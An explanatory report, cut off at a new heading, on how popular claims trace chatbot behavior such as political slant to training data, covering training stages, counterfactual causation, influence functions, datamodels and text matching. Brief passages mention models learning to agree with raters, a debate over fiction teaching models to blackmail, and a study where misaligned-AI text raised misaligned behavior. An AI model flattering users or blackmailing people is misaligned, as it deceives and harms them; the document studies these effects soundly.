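# Popular Explanations of AI Model Behavior and the Evidence from Training Data

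## What it means to say that a behavior came from training data

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. It learns to do this first from trillions of words of web pages, papers and code, then from a far smaller set of conversations and ratings that turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Developers write few of a model's opinions or habits by hand, so when a chatbot takes sides in politics or shows an odd tic, people look for a source in its training data. They name Reddit, science fiction, state media or the foreign workers who rated its answers. This report calls such a public claim a popular explanation when it is made without testing the named source's effect. Researchers can test for an effect by retraining a model on altered data or by using training data attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much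 particular training examples contributed to a behavior.

Political slant in AI models has at least three proposed explanations. When The Washington Post put political questions to six leading models, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, start from the hypothesis that political bias comes from the composition of the training data. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, attributes geopolitical bias to post-training, the later work that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The LessWrong essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* points to the test itself. In its replication, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-only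 answers 38.0% of the time. The share fell to 16.7% without the test's word limit, and to 9.3% without the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's question.

These explanations conflict less than they seem to. A tight word limit may explain why an answer presents only one side without explaining why that side is so often the left's.

### The stages that shape an answer

Most developers disclose only part of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every training stage of a family of models, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The paper's figures give a fair idea of which data is used at each stage.

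| Stage | Material in Olmo 3 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages (76.1%), academic PDFs (13.6%), code (6.9%), mathematics, encyclopedias | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected web pages, code, synthetic mathematics, questions and answers, instructions | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example conversations | 2.15 million prompts |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 260,000 prompts |

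Pretraining, the first and largest stage, adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers it consists of, until it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) well. This stage can shape nearly anything about the model, including its languages, facts, styles, and the range of opinions it can voice. The training data differs greatly from the internet as people browse it. Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion crawled documents, filtered out 84.6% of them, and removed duplicates until 9.7 billion remained. They then gave extra weight to science and software, and repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04% of the final mix, and Reddit isn't listed as a separate source.

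Midtraining continues next-word prediction on selected, higher-quality data, mostly to strengthen particular skills. This data does include Reddit, in the form of synthetic questions and answers that make up 5.9% of the mix. It also includes instruction data and reasoning traces from other companies' models. A further stage of training on long documents produces the base model, which is the model before post-training. By then, it has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text.

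Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives the example of a base model that reads a question about the capital of France and may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. SFT teaches it to answer "Paris", a fact it had already learned. As few as a thousand examples can be enough to teach a model to answer this way. SFT sets the format and manner of the answers, and it can also pass on the views of whoever wrote the example answers. For Olmo 3, other models often wrote them, and the team replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

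Preference training then teaches the model to favor answers that people or other models rate higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators rank several answers to one prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the assistant learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on pairs of better and worse answers, without a second model. Either method can change which of several possible answers a model gives, and with it tone, caution and deference. Raters tend to like agreement, as Timoneda notes, so models learn to agree with users. No human rated Olmo 3's pairs, though. The team took the better answer from a large model and the worse one from a small model, or had a GPT model judge, so if foreign annotators caused a habit of Olmo 3, they did so at some other stage. The chat model's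 training ends with a round of reinforcement learning that rewards good answers to chat, mathematics and coding tasks.

A model's answers can change even when its weights do not. A system prompt can include instructions for handling political questions, a classifier can block a request, and a filter can alter the reply. Some products also retrieve documents and give them to the model along with the question. Timoneda writes that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced a behavior.

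The size of a training stage also doesn't settle whether a behavior came from it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining data, 34 billion of midtraining data and 1.6 billion of post-training data for OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an earlier model from the same institute. Post-training accounts for about 0.035% of the total, yet it is what makes the model answer questions at all.

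### A counterfactual definition

To say that data caused a behavior is to say something about a model that nobody trained. The idea comes from philosophy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* puts it, "c caused e" can mean that if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred; David Lewis gave the best-known version in 1973. Models call for a version in degrees. A body of data caused a behavior, at least in part, if the behavior would have been rarer had this data been absent and all else equal:

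effect of the data = rate of the behavior with the data − rate without it

To say that a behavior came from certain training data is to say that, all else equal, the model would show the behavior less often without that data. The data need not be the only cause, and removing it need not bring the rate to zero, as *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly. The claim should also specify what "all else equal" means, because a developer who removes a tenth of a corpus must either train on less text or replace what was removed, and the two comparisons may give different results.

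Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence is undefined until someone has specified the behavior to measure, the change to the data, and the training that follows the change. They tested this on an image classifier small enough to compute the counterfactuals exactly. Measuring the effect of removing each training example produced a different ranking from measuring the effect of giving it more weight, and approximation error could not explain the difference. Two researchers who measure different changes can therefore disagree about which data mattered most and both be right.

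The behavior also needs to be defined carefully. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* distinguishes several behaviors, including presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and declining political questions without good reason. The Washington Post's figure is about one-sided coverage, so an explanation of why models decline questions would not explain it.

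If two bodies of text are each enough to produce a slant, the slant remains when either one is removed. By the definition, neither caused it, which is absurd. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Hitchcock (2007) notes that many of them consider it a counterexample to the simple counterfactual test and that no fix is entirely satisfactory. It must be common in web text, because exact copies made up 67% of the pages that Ettinger and colleagues had left after filtering. The practical remedy is to remove the whole group of texts at once. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, defines a group's influence this way, by comparing a model trained on everything with one trained without the group. The drawback is that groups defined broadly enough to pass the test can make for vague explanations. "Text by people who share this opinion" will pass far more easily than "Reddit", but it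 is far less informative.

### Kinds of evidence, from weak to strong

Popular explanations usually rest on one of three weaker claims: that the training data contains similar text, that the amount of such text rises and falls with the behavior, or that an attribution method ranks the text highly. Each is worth knowing, but none is the counterfactual claim that the model would have behaved differently if it had been trained without that text.

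Resemblance between a model's output and its training data is the easiest link to establish. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace, a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its full training data within seconds. A match shows that the model had the chance to learn a phrase, and finding no similar text in the corpus is evidence against a claimed source. But a corpus of trillions of words contains matches for most opinions and their opposites, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the output.

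Correlation can help test whether particular text caused a behavior. Several studies have found that models are more accurate about a fact when its terms, such as "Paris" and "France", appear together more often in the corpus. If a behavior doesn't vary with the amount of text said to cause it, the explanation is doubtful. If it does, both may still have a common cause. A famous city appears in more documents of every kind, and the model could have learned the fact from any of them.

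Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and comparing them shows when a behavior appeared. The usual comparison is between a base model and its chat model. A slant already at full strength in the base model did not begin in post-training. It may still have begun in midtraining, with text written by other chat models, so finding it in the base model does not show that it came from the web. The comparison also cannot identify which documents within a stage produced the behavior. When further stages follow, the difference before and after a stage is not quite that stage's effect on the finished model. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a stage's effect more strictly, as the difference between the final model and one that skipped that stage's updates but went through all the others.

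Some methods estimate the influence of single documents. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. A datamodel, fitted on many training runs, predicts outputs from which examples were in the training set. Such scores can narrow a huge corpus to a short list of documents that may have influenced an output. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which applies these methods to models for tabular data, treats a score as a hypothesis about influence that only an intervention can confirm. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the methods perform worse when there are redundant documents and distractors, both of which are common on the web. They do better on planted facts. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes a test with deliberately corrupted examples, in which Canada replaces Italy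 as the home of a cheese. Removing the ten top-ranked examples for each entity and retraining reduced false answers more than removing ten chosen by simpler methods. It is debatable whether an estimate for specific documents is stronger evidence than a clean measurement of the difference between two checkpoints. Although it is only an estimate, it comes closer to answering the question that popular explanations raise.

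Ablation is the strongest evidence because researchers remove, add or alter the suspect data, retrain the model, and compare the two versions. Nadkarni and colleagues used it to test the correlation between how well a model learns a fact and how often the fact's two terms appear in the same document. Shared mentions helped the model learn, but less than the popular reading of the correlation suggests. The researchers went back to the stretch of training just before a model learned a set of facts, replaced every document in which both terms of a fact appeared, and trained again. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. The learning disappeared only when they replaced all documents containing either term.

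The same experiments show the limits of ablation. The more drastic version replaced 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% for the milder one, and removing that many can also change the subject matter and vocabulary of the corpus. Identical reruns gave different results, which the team attributes to noise from spreading training across many processors. They therefore ran each condition five times, since a difference between a single pair of models might have been due to chance. The models had 1 billion and 7 billion weights and were early in training, so applying the result to a frontier model is reasonable but still a guess.

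### Cause and cure, taught and elicited

In a hypothetical example, a base model shows a behavior in 40% of its answers. The chat model still shows it in 40% of answers after post-training recipe A, but in 5% after recipe B.

Recipe A leaves the behavior at 40% of answers, while recipe B lowers it by 35 points, to 5%. Recipe B's success does not show that bad post-training caused the behavior, because the model was already at 40% before recipe A. Finding out where that 40% came from requires pretraining another model without the suspect text. If that model showed the behavior in 10% of answers, both before and after recipe A, the text would account for 30 points under recipe A. Under recipe B it could account for at most 5, since only 5% of answers show the behavior at all. The effect of a source thus depends on the training that comes after it, and the same web pages can matter a great deal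 in one company's product and hardly at all in another's. A developer who chose recipe A over recipe B left the behavior 35 points more common, which bears on the developer's responsibility but not on where the behavior came from. Arguments about whether stories of evil AI taught models to blackmail people are also prone to confusing a failure to remove a behavior with its origin.

Changing pretraining data can also reduce a bad behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI made misaligned behavior more common, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them. This is good evidence that such text can change behavior. However, the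 drop to 9% measures only the effect of adding text, so it doesn't show how much of the 45% came from what people had already written about AI.

When a behavior appears only after post-training, a second distinction is between taught behavior, which the training stage creates, and elicited behavior, which the model could already produce and the stage only brings out. Suppose the base model shows a behavior in 0% of answers and the chat model shows it in 40%. Post-training is a cause by the counterfactual definition, whether it taught the behavior or elicited it. If it elicited the behavior, pretraining is also a cause, because without the earlier text there would have been nothing to bring out. Each stage can then account for all 40 points, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage is due to each.

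Many researchers think post-training usually elicits behaviors that a model already learned in pretraining. According to the persona selection model, summarized in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and post-training selects one and refines it into the assistant. The superficial alignment hypothesis similarly holds that models learn almost all their skills in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches them which format to use. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps rising through a great deal of post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to make the dispute measurable, using the length of the program that must be added to a model to get good performance. After post-training, far shorter programs reach the same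 strong performance. On this measure, whether a behavior was taught or elicited is a matter of degree. That seems right, because a behavior that a one-line prompt draws out of a base model was already there, while one that takes a million examples is hard to call latent.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgment known from human psychology, come from pretraining or fine-tuning. On one measure of belief bias, the pull of prior beliefs on judgments of logic, T5 went from −0.03 before fine-tuning to 0.50 after it, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. Comparing only these scores would suggest that the fine-tuning data caused the changes. To check, the researchers fine-tuned each base model on the other's instruction data, repeating every run with three random seeds. On the measures where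 the two models had originally moved in opposite directions, most of the retrained models kept the direction of their base model. Across 32 biases, models resembled each other more when they shared a base model than when they shared instruction data. The difference is real, but both clustering scores were low, at 0.104 and 0.028 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. Llama 2 and Mistral models showed the same pattern. Because T5 and OLMo differ in architecture as well as pretraining data, the experiment traces the biases to the base model but can't show that the pretraining data caused them, or identify which text did.

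## How influence functions and datamodels estimate the effect of training data

Tracing a behavior to the base model still leaves billions of documents that might have caused it. The most direct way to measure one document's effect is leave-one-out retraining, an ablation that removes only that document. Nobody can do this for every document in a large corpus, so researchers estimate the result, either with influence functions, which apply calculus to a single trained model, or with datamodels, which apply simple statistics to thousands of trained models.

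### Why researchers don't retrain without each document

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, on 365 million web passages. Measuring each passage's effect by retraining the model without it would take 365 million pretraining runs, which is impractical.

Noise between training runs is just as serious a problem. Results differ even when a run is repeated identically, and new random starting parameters and data order add more variation. Suppose runs on the same data differ by about one percentage point in how often the model's answers express a given opinion, and one document changes this rate by a thousandth of a point. Detecting that effect would take millions of runs, because the number needed grows with the square of the ratio of noise to effect.

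*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes two ways to deal with the randomness in training. A researcher can average over many runs to estimate a document's effect on a typical model trained this way. Or the researcher can fix the starting values and the data order, so that the same data always produces the same model, and study the effect on that model alone. It is rarely clear which effect a popular explanation refers to. If models from six companies all lean left, the average effect is the relevant one, because an accident of a single run can't explain a pattern across all of them. An odd phrase that appears in one release and disappears in the next may well be such an accident.

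Averages can also hide an effect. A document might make the model more left-wing in some training runs and more right-wing in others without changing the mean. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes predicting how the whole spread of outputs depends on the data. It reports training examples that change the spread drastically without necessarily changing the mean.

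### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where they measure how much an estimate depends on single observations. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to modern machine learning. The method changes a document's weight very slightly instead of removing it, because calculus can give the effect of a very small change without retraining.

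Write θ for all the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on document z, a number that is high when the model predicts the document badly. Training on N documents looks for the parameters θ* with the lowest average loss. Now give document z a small extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

When ε is 0, this is the original model. When ε is −1/N, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which is the same as removing z.

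The next step finds how far the parameters shift. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero in every direction. The gradient, written ∇, lists the slopes for all the parameters, so at the minimum it must be zero:

(1/N) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This has to stay true as ε changes. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

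Here H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

What remains is to carry the shift over to the output. Let f(θ) be the output of interest, such as the log-probability that the model gives to a left-leaning answer. The chain rule multiplies the shift in the parameters by the sensitivity of f to them, and setting ε to −1/N turns the result into an estimate for removal:

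**change in f from removing z ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)**

The right-hand gradient, ∇L(z, θ*), points in the direction that makes the model worse at predicting z, and the parameters tend to move that way when z is removed. The left-hand gradient, ∇f(θ*), gives the sensitivity of the output to each parameter. The raised T means that the formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. H⁻¹ adjusts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. If moving the parameters in some direction would make the model much worse on the rest of the corpus, z has little influence in that direction. The formula's sign depends on whether a paper describes adding or removing a document.

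Influence differs from similarity because it accounts, through H⁻¹, for how strongly the training loss resists changes to the model's parameters. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed which training images helped it recognize a particular 7. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appeared to help and every image of a 1 appeared to hurt. With it, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful. Measured with H⁻¹, these 7s were so unlike the test image that training on them made the model less confident that the test image was a 7.

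### A worked example with ten documents

Suppose a corpus has ten documents. Six express an opinion and score 1, while four don't and score 0. The "model" has a single parameter θ, the mean of the scores, which is 0.6. The mean minimizes the average squared error, so the formula applies with the loss ½(θ − x)² for a document with score x. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for a document scoring 1 is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The output is the parameter itself, so its gradient is 1.

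The estimated effect of removing one such document is −0.4/10 = −0.04. Actually removing it leaves five 1s among nine documents, a mean of 5/9 or about 0.556, so the true change is −0.044. The estimate is good. It gets worse as more of the 1s go:

| Documents scoring 1 that are removed | Actual mean | Mean predicted by adding up influences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.52 |
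| 3 | 0.429 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.36 |

When all six are removed, no remaining document expresses the opinion and the mean is 0, but the summed estimates predict 0.36. The true change from removing k of them is −0.4k/(10 − k), while the estimate is −0.4k/10. The estimate understates the change because each remaining document counts for more as the corpus shrinks, but the formula uses a Hessian computed on all ten documents, including the removed ones.

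The accuracy of the estimate depends on which documents are removed as well as how many. Removing three 1s and two 0s halves the corpus but leaves the mean at 0.6, exactly as the summed influences predict (3 × −0.04 + 2 × 0.06 = 0). The estimate fails when the removed documents all shift the mean in the same direction. Popular explanations usually involve this kind of removal, because they attribute a model's behavior to a whole website or genre that pushes it in one direction.

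The same difficulty arises in real models, though less neatly. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed many kinds of groups from real datasets and found that the summed influences correlated well with the actual effects, even where the errors in size were large. They also showed mathematically that this correlation need not hold. Scores for single documents can be more misleading when used to choose a training set. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), image classifiers trained on the top-scoring examples did worse than classifiers trained on random ones, because the selection omitted entire classes of images. The paper proposes adding a term for how examples interact. Summing the scores of individual Reddit posts or science fiction stories therefore does not measure their effect as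 a group.

The estimated effect of a document also depends on which output is measured. Suppose the toy model states the opinion whenever its mean is above 0.5. Removing any single document doesn't change the output, so each of the ten has no measured effect, although removing two of the 1s stops the model from stating the opinion. This is one reason to measure the probability of an answer, which changes smoothly, and not just whether the model gives that answer.

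### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation requires that the average loss have a single lowest point and that training have reached it. Neural networks meet neither condition. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that many parameter settings can fit the data equally well. The loss is then flat in some directions, so H has no inverse, just as zero has none. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money and avoid overfitting. At such a point the loss may curve downward in some directions, and the formula would give the wrong sign in those directions.

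The standard fix replaces H⁻¹ with (G + λI)⁻¹. The matrix G, called the Gauss-Newton Hessian, approximates H but has no negative curvature. The damping term λI adds a little positive curvature in every direction so that none is flat. These changes ensure that the inverse exists, but they also change what the result means.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke the mismatch with actual retraining into five parts. Two are plain errors of calculation, from treating a curved response as a straight line and from solving the equations only approximately. For most networks these were at least ten times smaller than the rest of the mismatch. The other three arise because the formula describes a different experiment:

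- It starts from the finished model, while leave-one-out retraining starts from scratch.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- Continuing to train an unfinished model changes it even if no document is removed, and the formula leaves this change out.

Bae and colleagues found that influence functions closely approximate the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the finished model would change if one document were given less weight while the model's parameters and its predictions on other data stayed close to what they were. A popular explanation needs a somewhat different counterfactual, although this one seems reasonable to know and arguably improves matters by leaving out the effect of extra training. If a body of text affected how the model learned everything after it, a calculation that stays close to the finished model may miss most of that effect.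 Grosse and colleagues expect this kind of failure where training reorganizes a model's internal workings.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that influence functions are the limit of unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of a data change through every training step. This result does not assume a single minimum, so the formula may be better founded than its original derivation suggests.

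Influence functions are also harder to apply to chatbots, because the formula assumes one training objective and chatbots are trained in several stages. Grosse and colleagues studied answers from a fine-tuned AI assistant but calculated the influence scores for pretrained models. Such scores estimate how much a web page or book makes the pretrained model more likely to write the assistant's words. They don't measure the effect of the example conversations and ratings used in post-training.

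### Approximations that make the formula computable

For Chang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, the Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries. No computer can store that matrix, let alone invert it. The formula also requires a gradient for every document in the corpus, each with 8 billion entries.

A researcher typically has a few outputs to explain and millions of candidate documents, so it takes much less computation to multiply each output's gradient by H⁻¹ and compare the result with every document's gradient than to multiply every document's gradient by H⁻¹. Koh and Liang approximated the product of H⁻¹ and the output's gradient step by step, without writing out H. On large models this can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, so newer methods replace the Hessian with something much simpler.

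**Gradient similarity** leaves out the Hessian. A document scores highly if training on it would move the parameters in the direction that makes the output more likely. One version, TracIn, adds up these scores over checkpoints saved during training. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that takes less computation because it scores documents only on the final model. Without a measure of resistance, directions that nearly every document pushes in can dominate the score, as in the handwritten digits example.

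**TrackStar**, from Chang and colleagues, corrects for such directions in several steps. It divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, which the training software has already estimated. It then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar gradients are to each other. Next, it uses a small approximation of the Hessian, estimated from the compressed gradients, to reduce the weight of common directions, including those that only reflect the wording of the test questions. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length and compares the document's gradient with the query's. The compressed gradients can be stored and reused for any later query, which allowed Chang and colleagues to score all 160 billion tokens of their corpus.

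The scaling in the last step stops documents with unusually large gradients from appearing at the top of every list, but it also discards information about the gradients' size. TrackStar scores, which run from −1 to 1, can rank documents but don't measure by how many percentage points a document changed an answer. Adding up the scores for a website therefore wouldn't give the website's effect, even without the group problem.

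**K-FAC** (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) stays closer to the original formula. It treats the network's layers as independent, so each has its own, smaller Hessian. Within a layer, the gradient is the product of the signals entering the layer and the error signals coming back from the output. K-FAC assumes these are statistically independent, so it can build the layer's Hessian from two small tables, one for each kind of signal, and invert it by inverting only those tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full Hessian would have a trillion entries, while the two tables have two million in total.

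The independence assumption makes K-FAC's estimate of the amount of curvature somewhat inaccurate. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, makes another pass over the data to measure the curvature along each of the main directions K-FAC found. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence functions for models of up to 52 billion parameters, about 170 times larger than any before. They included only one type of layer and searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so they may have missed even more influential documents.

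Another approach, described by Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, avoids the Hessian by replacing the single trained setting of the parameters with an average over many plausible ones. They tested it on models of about 3 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues found K-FAC the most consistent of the better-known approximations and gradient similarity the weakest, though how well any of them finds the right documents is a separate question.

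### Datamodels

A datamodel estimates the effect of training data by brute force. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, who introduced the method, proceed as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for instance half of it each time.
2. Train a new model on each subset.
3. Give every model the same test input and record the output.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset.

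The formula looks only at membership and ignores what the examples contain:

predicted output = b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_N m_N

Here mᵢ is 1 if example i was in the subset and 0 if it wasn't, and b is a constant. Each fitted weight wᵢ estimates how including example i changes the output. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that any one output depends on relatively few examples.

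For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of the 50,000 training images. Each took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor. The linear formulas almost perfectly predicted the average output of classifiers trained on new subsets, which is surprising given how complicated neural network training is. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images was enough to make the classifier wrong.

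A datamodel weight measures the effect of replacing a document, while an influence score estimates the effect of removing it. The datamodel's subsets are all the same size, so a subset that includes one document has to leave out another. In the ten-document example, a datamodel fitted on sets of five would give a 1 a weight 0.2 higher than a 0, because replacing a 0 with a 1 raises the mean of five documents by 0.2. In the full corpus of ten, the same replacement raises the mean by only 0.1. Datamodels usually measure effects in subsets smaller than the full corpus, where each document has a larger effect.

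Training on random halves also helps with overdetermination. Suppose a model learns a slogan if it sees at least one of two identical pages. About a quarter of the random halves contain neither page, so a datamodel can pick up the pages' effect and would give each a weight of about 0.5. With ten copies, each weight falls to about 0.002, because almost every half contains at least one of the other nine. For a slogan repeated all over the web, researchers would still have to treat all the copies as one group.

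Datamodels describe a way of training rather than one particular model, because each subset of the data gets its own training run. They need no assumptions about Hessians or minima. But they are too expensive for chatbots, since a good datamodel may need tens or hundreds of thousands of runs, and few developers can afford to pretrain a large language model even a handful of times. Researchers can still fit datamodels on small models or on the much shorter fine-tuning stage, though the results may not carry over.

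### TRAK and MAGIC

Two further methods combine ideas from influence functions and datamodels. One is *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), which tries to match the accuracy of datamodels, which take too much computation to use routinely, with only a handful of trained models. TRAK relies on the fact that, for small changes to its parameters, a network behaves almost like a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients. This reduces the problem to logistic regression, for which statisticians already have a good formula for the effect of leaving out one example. TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection, applies the formula, and combines the results from several trained models to reduce noise. The calculation resembles an influence function, but the aim of predicting what happens on other subsets of the data comes from datamodels. In the paper's tests on image and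 language classifiers, TRAK was as effective as datamodels at 100 to 1,000 times the speed.

"TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" introduced the usual measure for comparing such methods, the linear datamodeling score. A researcher retrains models on random subsets of the data and predicts each model's output by adding up the scores the method assigned to the examples in its subset. The researcher then checks how well the predicted ranking of the models matches the real one, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

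MAGIC computes the influence function exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the random choices of a training run, so that the final output depends only on how much weight each example had. They then work backward from the output through every training step and add up each example's contributions. Since this differentiates the actual training run, the loss doesn't need to have a single minimum, and training doesn't need to have reached one. The training procedure must be smooth, meaning that a slightly larger change in the data has a proportionally larger effect. Many standard procedures have to be modified to meet this condition. When Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B language model without random 1% portions of the data, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

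That result suggests that approximations caused much of the older methods' poor record. Groups are still a problem, because even an exact influence function is a straight-line estimate, and MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed. In the ten-document example, it would give the same estimates of −0.04 for removing one document and 0.36 for removing all six. The accuracy measure also favors such methods because it uses random subsets, which resemble the full corpus, and the ten-document example shows that straight-line estimates do well in that case. Removing everything from one website is a harder test.

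MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as the original training for every output it explains. That is manageable for a small classifier and conceivable for fine-tuning, but explaining one answer in terms of a frontier model's pretraining would take several times the compute of the pretraining itself.

### Text matching

Text-matching tools need far less computation. OLMoTrace, by Liu and colleagues, uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. A program can find a phrase in the index by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 42 halvings for a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool looks for the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the corpus, then ranks the documents that contain them.

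OLMoTrace ranks documents using BM25, a standard formula from search engines. BM25 scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains, giving more weight to rare words and ignoring word order. Because BM25 doesn't need exact phrases, as OLMoTrace's matching does, researchers often use it alone as a baseline for attribution methods.

Neither method uses the model's parameters. Given the same answer and corpus, both would return the same documents whether the model had learned from them, ignored them, or never seen them. A match is therefore evidence that a document resembles the answer, not that it affected the model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls the search for supporting sources corroborative attribution and the search for data that shaped the model contributive attribution. Both are useful. A reader checking whether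 an answer is true needs a document that supports it, whether or not the model learned from that document.

Exact matching can also miss a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code breaks the long matches that OLMoTrace depends on. The remaining matches are short fragments common to many files, and the true source no longer ranks first. Exact matching has the same problem when a model restates an opinion in new words.

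Even a correct match to training text may not be in the part of the answer that needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a language model's moral judgments. Of the words that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and only about 1% in the decision itself. The decision is presumably the shortest part, so the 1% doesn't prove that the decisions were original. But a match in the reasoning shows only where the wording may have come from, not why the model decided as it did.

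Text that a search would never return can also have influence. In the ten-document example, a search for the opinion finds the six documents that express it, but removing one of the other four raises the mean from 0.6 to 0.667, a larger change than removing one of the six. Documents that make an answer less likely are also among its causes, and they need not resemble it.

Some studies combine text search with influence estimates. To save computing time, Grosse and colleagues tried selecting candidate documents by their word overlap with the model's answer before calculating their influence. A document that shares few words with the answer never receives a score this way, even if it strongly affected that answer. When a study reports that the most influential documents resemble the output, it helps to check whether the candidates came from a text search.

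## The view that models inherit their opinions from the web

The simplest explanation of a chatbot's opinions is that the model learned them from its pretraining text. If most web pages about a politician are critical, a model predicts those pages better by giving criticism a higher probability than praise, so it will tend to be critical when it writes about the politician. On this view, the model learned its opinions the same way it learned grammar and geography, and nobody at the company chose them.

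Public figures who hold this view usually also assign blame. In December 2023, after complaints that his company xAI's chatbot, Grok, gave left-leaning answers, Elon Musk blamed the internet it had learned from, which he said was overrun with woke nonsense. In September 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, called Wikipedia hopelessly biased and complained that AI developers treat it as a trusted source for training, but like Musk, he offered no test of his claim.

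Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026) presents a more careful version of this view, arguing that political institutions shape what text exists, and so what models can learn. If a government forbids its newspapers to criticize it, a model trained on text in that country's language will have less criticism of that government in its training data. The article also tries to test the claim, which Musk and Sacks did not do.

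### Training on partisan text

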